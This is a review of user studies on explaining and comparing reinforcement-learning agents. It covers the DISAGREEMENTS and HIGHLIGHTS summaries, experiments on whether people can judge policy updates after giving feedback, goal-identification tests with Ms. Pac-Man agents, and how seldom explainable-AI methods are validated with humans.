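Showing people situations where two policies act differently can help them compare the policies. Amitai and Amir (2021) developed the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm for this in *I Don't Think So*. An older algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, summarises each agent separately with a video of moments when its choice of action matters most according to its own Q-values. HIGHLIGHTS may select the same moments for two competent agents, and the agents may act alike in them, so their videos can look similar even if the agents differ elsewhere.

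DISAGREEMENTS runs one agent, the leader, and checks at every step which action the other would choose. When their choices differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the program records where it ends up. The program then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. Later the two agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

This can produce too many disagreements to watch, so the program ranks them by importance. It rescales both agents' value estimates to between 0 and 1 and adds them for each of the two end states. The importance of the disagreement is the difference between the two sums. If the agents rate the leader's end state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other end state at 0.4 and 0.3, the importance is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1. If one agent overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but they end up in much the same place, the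 importance is close to zero. The ranking should therefore leave out much of the policy churn between checkpoints.

It can also leave out a serious disagreement. If each agent rates its own end state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, both sums are 1.2 and the importance is zero, even though the agents rank the two end states in opposite order.

Amitai and Amir tested the videos on 74 people, using three agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Participants watched videos of two agents at a time and picked the better player. Those who saw DISAGREEMENTS videos did significantly better on all three pairs than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos. Some of the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping between logs. Two of the agents differed only in how long they had trained (1,000 or 2,000 episodes),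 so comparing them is much like comparing two checkpoints.

The results were less clear in a second study, where 45 people watched highway agents trained with different rewards and said which agent more strongly showed a trait such as keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better on one of the two pairs of agents. But this was mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS video of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it only in the rightmost lane, which made it look like the agent trained to keep right. The ranking may partly explain the weaker results, since it favours cases where both agents agree on which outcome is better, and these agents had different goals. The type of video made no significant difference to people's confidence or satisfaction in either study.

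*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) compares two agents' preferences by using the same procedure to collect the states they reach after disagreeing.

### Judging an update after giving feedback

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) report the most direct test of whether people can judge an update. They recruited 308 people online and kept the results of 280, excluding those who gave no relevant feedback or failed an attention check.

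The agent moved around a grid containing coloured balls, lava and a goal. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants learned these rules, played three practice games, and then went through five rounds of feedback. In each round they watched the agent play on one board and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The program then proposed the policy, from a small set trained in advance, that best matched all the corrections so far. Participants were warned that an update could make the agent better or worse.

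Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, which differed in how they saw the old and new policies.

| Group | What participants saw | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Only a notice that the agent had been updated | 69 |
| Same context | Both policies, side by side, on the board where they had given feedback | 62 |
| Random context | Both policies, side by side, on a randomly chosen board | 76 |
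| Salient contrast | Both policies, side by side, on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

The control group had to accept every update, but the other participants could keep the old policy instead. Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as generally correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 boards, and as locally correct if it scored higher on the feedback board.

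The salient-contrast group made significantly more choices that were correct in general than any other group. The same-context group did best on the feedback board, although its lead over the control group was not statistically significant. When an update improved the agent, the same-context group made the locally correct choice 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for the salient-contrast group.

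The largest difference came when the new policy did not improve in general. The salient-contrast group correctly rejected it 72.7 per cent of the time, while the same-context group, which watched the agent on the familiar board, did so only 42.0 per cent of the time.

The evidence for the overall comparisons is somewhat weaker than it looks. The test statistics are too large to come from one value per participant, so the researchers seem to have treated each person's five choices as independent. Those choices are probably related, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

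### Did people assume their feedback had helped?

Solomon and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume their feedback has improved the agent, and that salient contrasts counteract this tendency. They expected this bias because earlier research had found that people trust automated systems too readily.

Some of the same-context group's mistakes may instead have come from correctly seeing an improvement on an unrepresentative feedback board. In the control group, 74 per cent of updates improved the score on the feedback board, but only 65 per cent improved the average over all 18 boards. At least a quarter of the updates that didn't improve the average must therefore have improved the score on the feedback board. This explanation assumes that the same was true in the same-context group.

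To separate the bias from misleading evidence, researchers could ask people whether the update had helped before showing them either policy. The control group came closest to this, but it had no choice to make. Researchers could also have some people judge updates that were based on someone else's feedback. If they rejected more harmful updates than people judging the results of their own feedback, people's belief in their own feedback would be part of the problem.

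### Trust in the updated agent

After five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score. The salient-contrast group chose the agent most often. The difference was statistically significant compared with the random-context group, but fell just short of significance compared with the other two groups, even with one-sided tests.

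People in the salient-contrast group also ended up with better agents, which averaged 9.77 over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 in the random-context group and 8.11 in the control group. The gap between the salient-contrast and control groups is less than half the value of one blue ball, and part of it must exist because the control group couldn't reject bad updates. The salient-contrast group was the only one in which people who trusted the agent with the last game had significantly better agents than those who didn't. This is good evidence that their trust depended on how well the agent played.

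Satisfaction ratings did not reliably indicate how well people judged the updates. Average satisfaction was 4.98 in the same-context group, 4.90 in the salient-contrast group and 4.61 in the random-context group, and the differences were not significant. But the same-context group gave significantly higher ratings than the other two when asked whether the demonstrations showed how their feedback had changed the agent.

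Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is much simpler than real applications and that the participants were not experts. The updates also replaced one fully trained policy with another, whereas two checkpoints from a single run may differ more subtly.

Choosing the most informative board also required a formula for what the user wanted. With that formula, the program could have displayed both policies' average scores instead. Many real users can't write their preferences as a formula. For them, a program would need another way to choose boards, such as the agents' own value estimates, which Amitai and Amir used. Even with the right formula, the board with the biggest difference can be misleading. If a new policy scores 1 point more on 17 boards and 10 points less on the eighteenth, it is better on average, but the demonstration would show the one board where it is worse.

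### Feeling informed and being right

People can also feel that they understand an agent when they don't. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as soon as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

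| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers based on it were little better than guesses. When they were very confident in those answers, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. The reward forecast worked mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a goal differ from those a neural network uses.

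In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation as well as how they feel about it. When explanations are meant to help developers find faults, they suggest asking people to predict an agent's next actions or its goal, or to find a change in the state that would make it act differently. They also recommend including a group that receives no explanation, since people may guess well without one.

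These measures need some adjustment for a changed agent. If two checkpoints take the same action in 90 per cent of states, someone who knows the old version and assumes nothing has changed will predict the new one correctly 90 per cent of the time. The test should concentrate on states where the checkpoints differ, with some others mixed in so that people can't score well by always predicting a change.

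### How seldom researchers test explanations on people

Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed on explainable reinforcement learning. Towers and colleagues report that the count was 16 of 74 in a later edition of the survey. In the 2022 edition, Milani and colleagues point out that a user study is needed to measure how understandable an explanation is or how much mental effort it takes. They add that some existing studies measure only whether people believe an explanation is useful, which doesn't show that it is.

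Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI, searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", and read the 253 that matched. Of these, 128 had tested their method on people, which is 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

This is probably a large underestimate, because a paper can include a user study without using one of those phrases in its abstract. Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would only be 7 per cent. But the counts by Milani and colleagues, from a small sample of papers in one part of the field, work out to 22 to 24 per cent. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which evaluated their methods with users. The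 true share may therefore be closer to 20 per cent than to 1 per cent, but most methods would still be untested on people.

Many of the existing studies are weak. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and that some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

### Weight graphs and influence scores

There appears to be no published user study of weight-change graphs or of influence scores for single training records. In the closest study, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues claimed that people could correctly identify the recorded episodes to which their method attributed a decision. The reproducibility study *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* repeated the experiment but could not support the claim because the original experiment was so limited.

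Even a large study of this kind would not settle whether the explanations help people judge a changed agent. If people pick the same episodes as the method, the method matches their intuition, but they may not have needed it. An attribution method is most useful when an agent has learned from an experience that nobody would have suspected, and in those cases people's choices should differ from the method's.

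A more useful study would borrow Solomon and colleagues' task. Everyone would see the same short videos of two checkpoints. One group would also see the weight-change graph, another would see a graph with its lines shuffled, and a third would see only the videos. If people chose the better checkpoint no more often with the real graph than with the shuffled one, the real graph would have failed as a guide to the update, even if it showed the weights accurately. To test influence scores, a study could show people either the 20 highest-scoring records or 20 random records from the same round, and ask them to predict what the agent had learned.

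### What developers need

Some might reply that these studies set the wrong standard, because developers need only a reliable diagnostic, not an explanation a layperson can follow. Gyevnar and Towers agree that different people need different explanations, and that one designed to help a researcher find a fault may not help users decide how far to trust the agent. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for comparing explanation methods, deliberately avoids using human judges. The paper warns that relying too much on human ratings can reward explanations for being persuasive, since people tend to prefer simple ones.

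This reply is convincing when nobody has to interpret the output. Suppose a program measures tailgating at every checkpoint and stops training if the result exceeds a set limit. The developer needs to know how often the program misses real tailgating and how often it stops a good run. The developer can measure both without a user study by training some agents with a reward that encourages tailgating and others without it.

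Someone has to interpret weight-change graphs, saliency maps and lists of influential records, and even experts can misinterpret them. The poorly supported saliency-map claims that Atrey and colleagues reviewed came from researchers. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident in their understanding of explanation methods they helped to design.

One could test these tools by planting a known fault in a training run, such as a reward with the wrong sign for one kind of collision, and asking developers to find it. Half the developers would have the tool, and the other half would have only the usual training curves and videos. The tool would be useful if it helped developers find the fault more often or sooner, even if no layperson could understand it.
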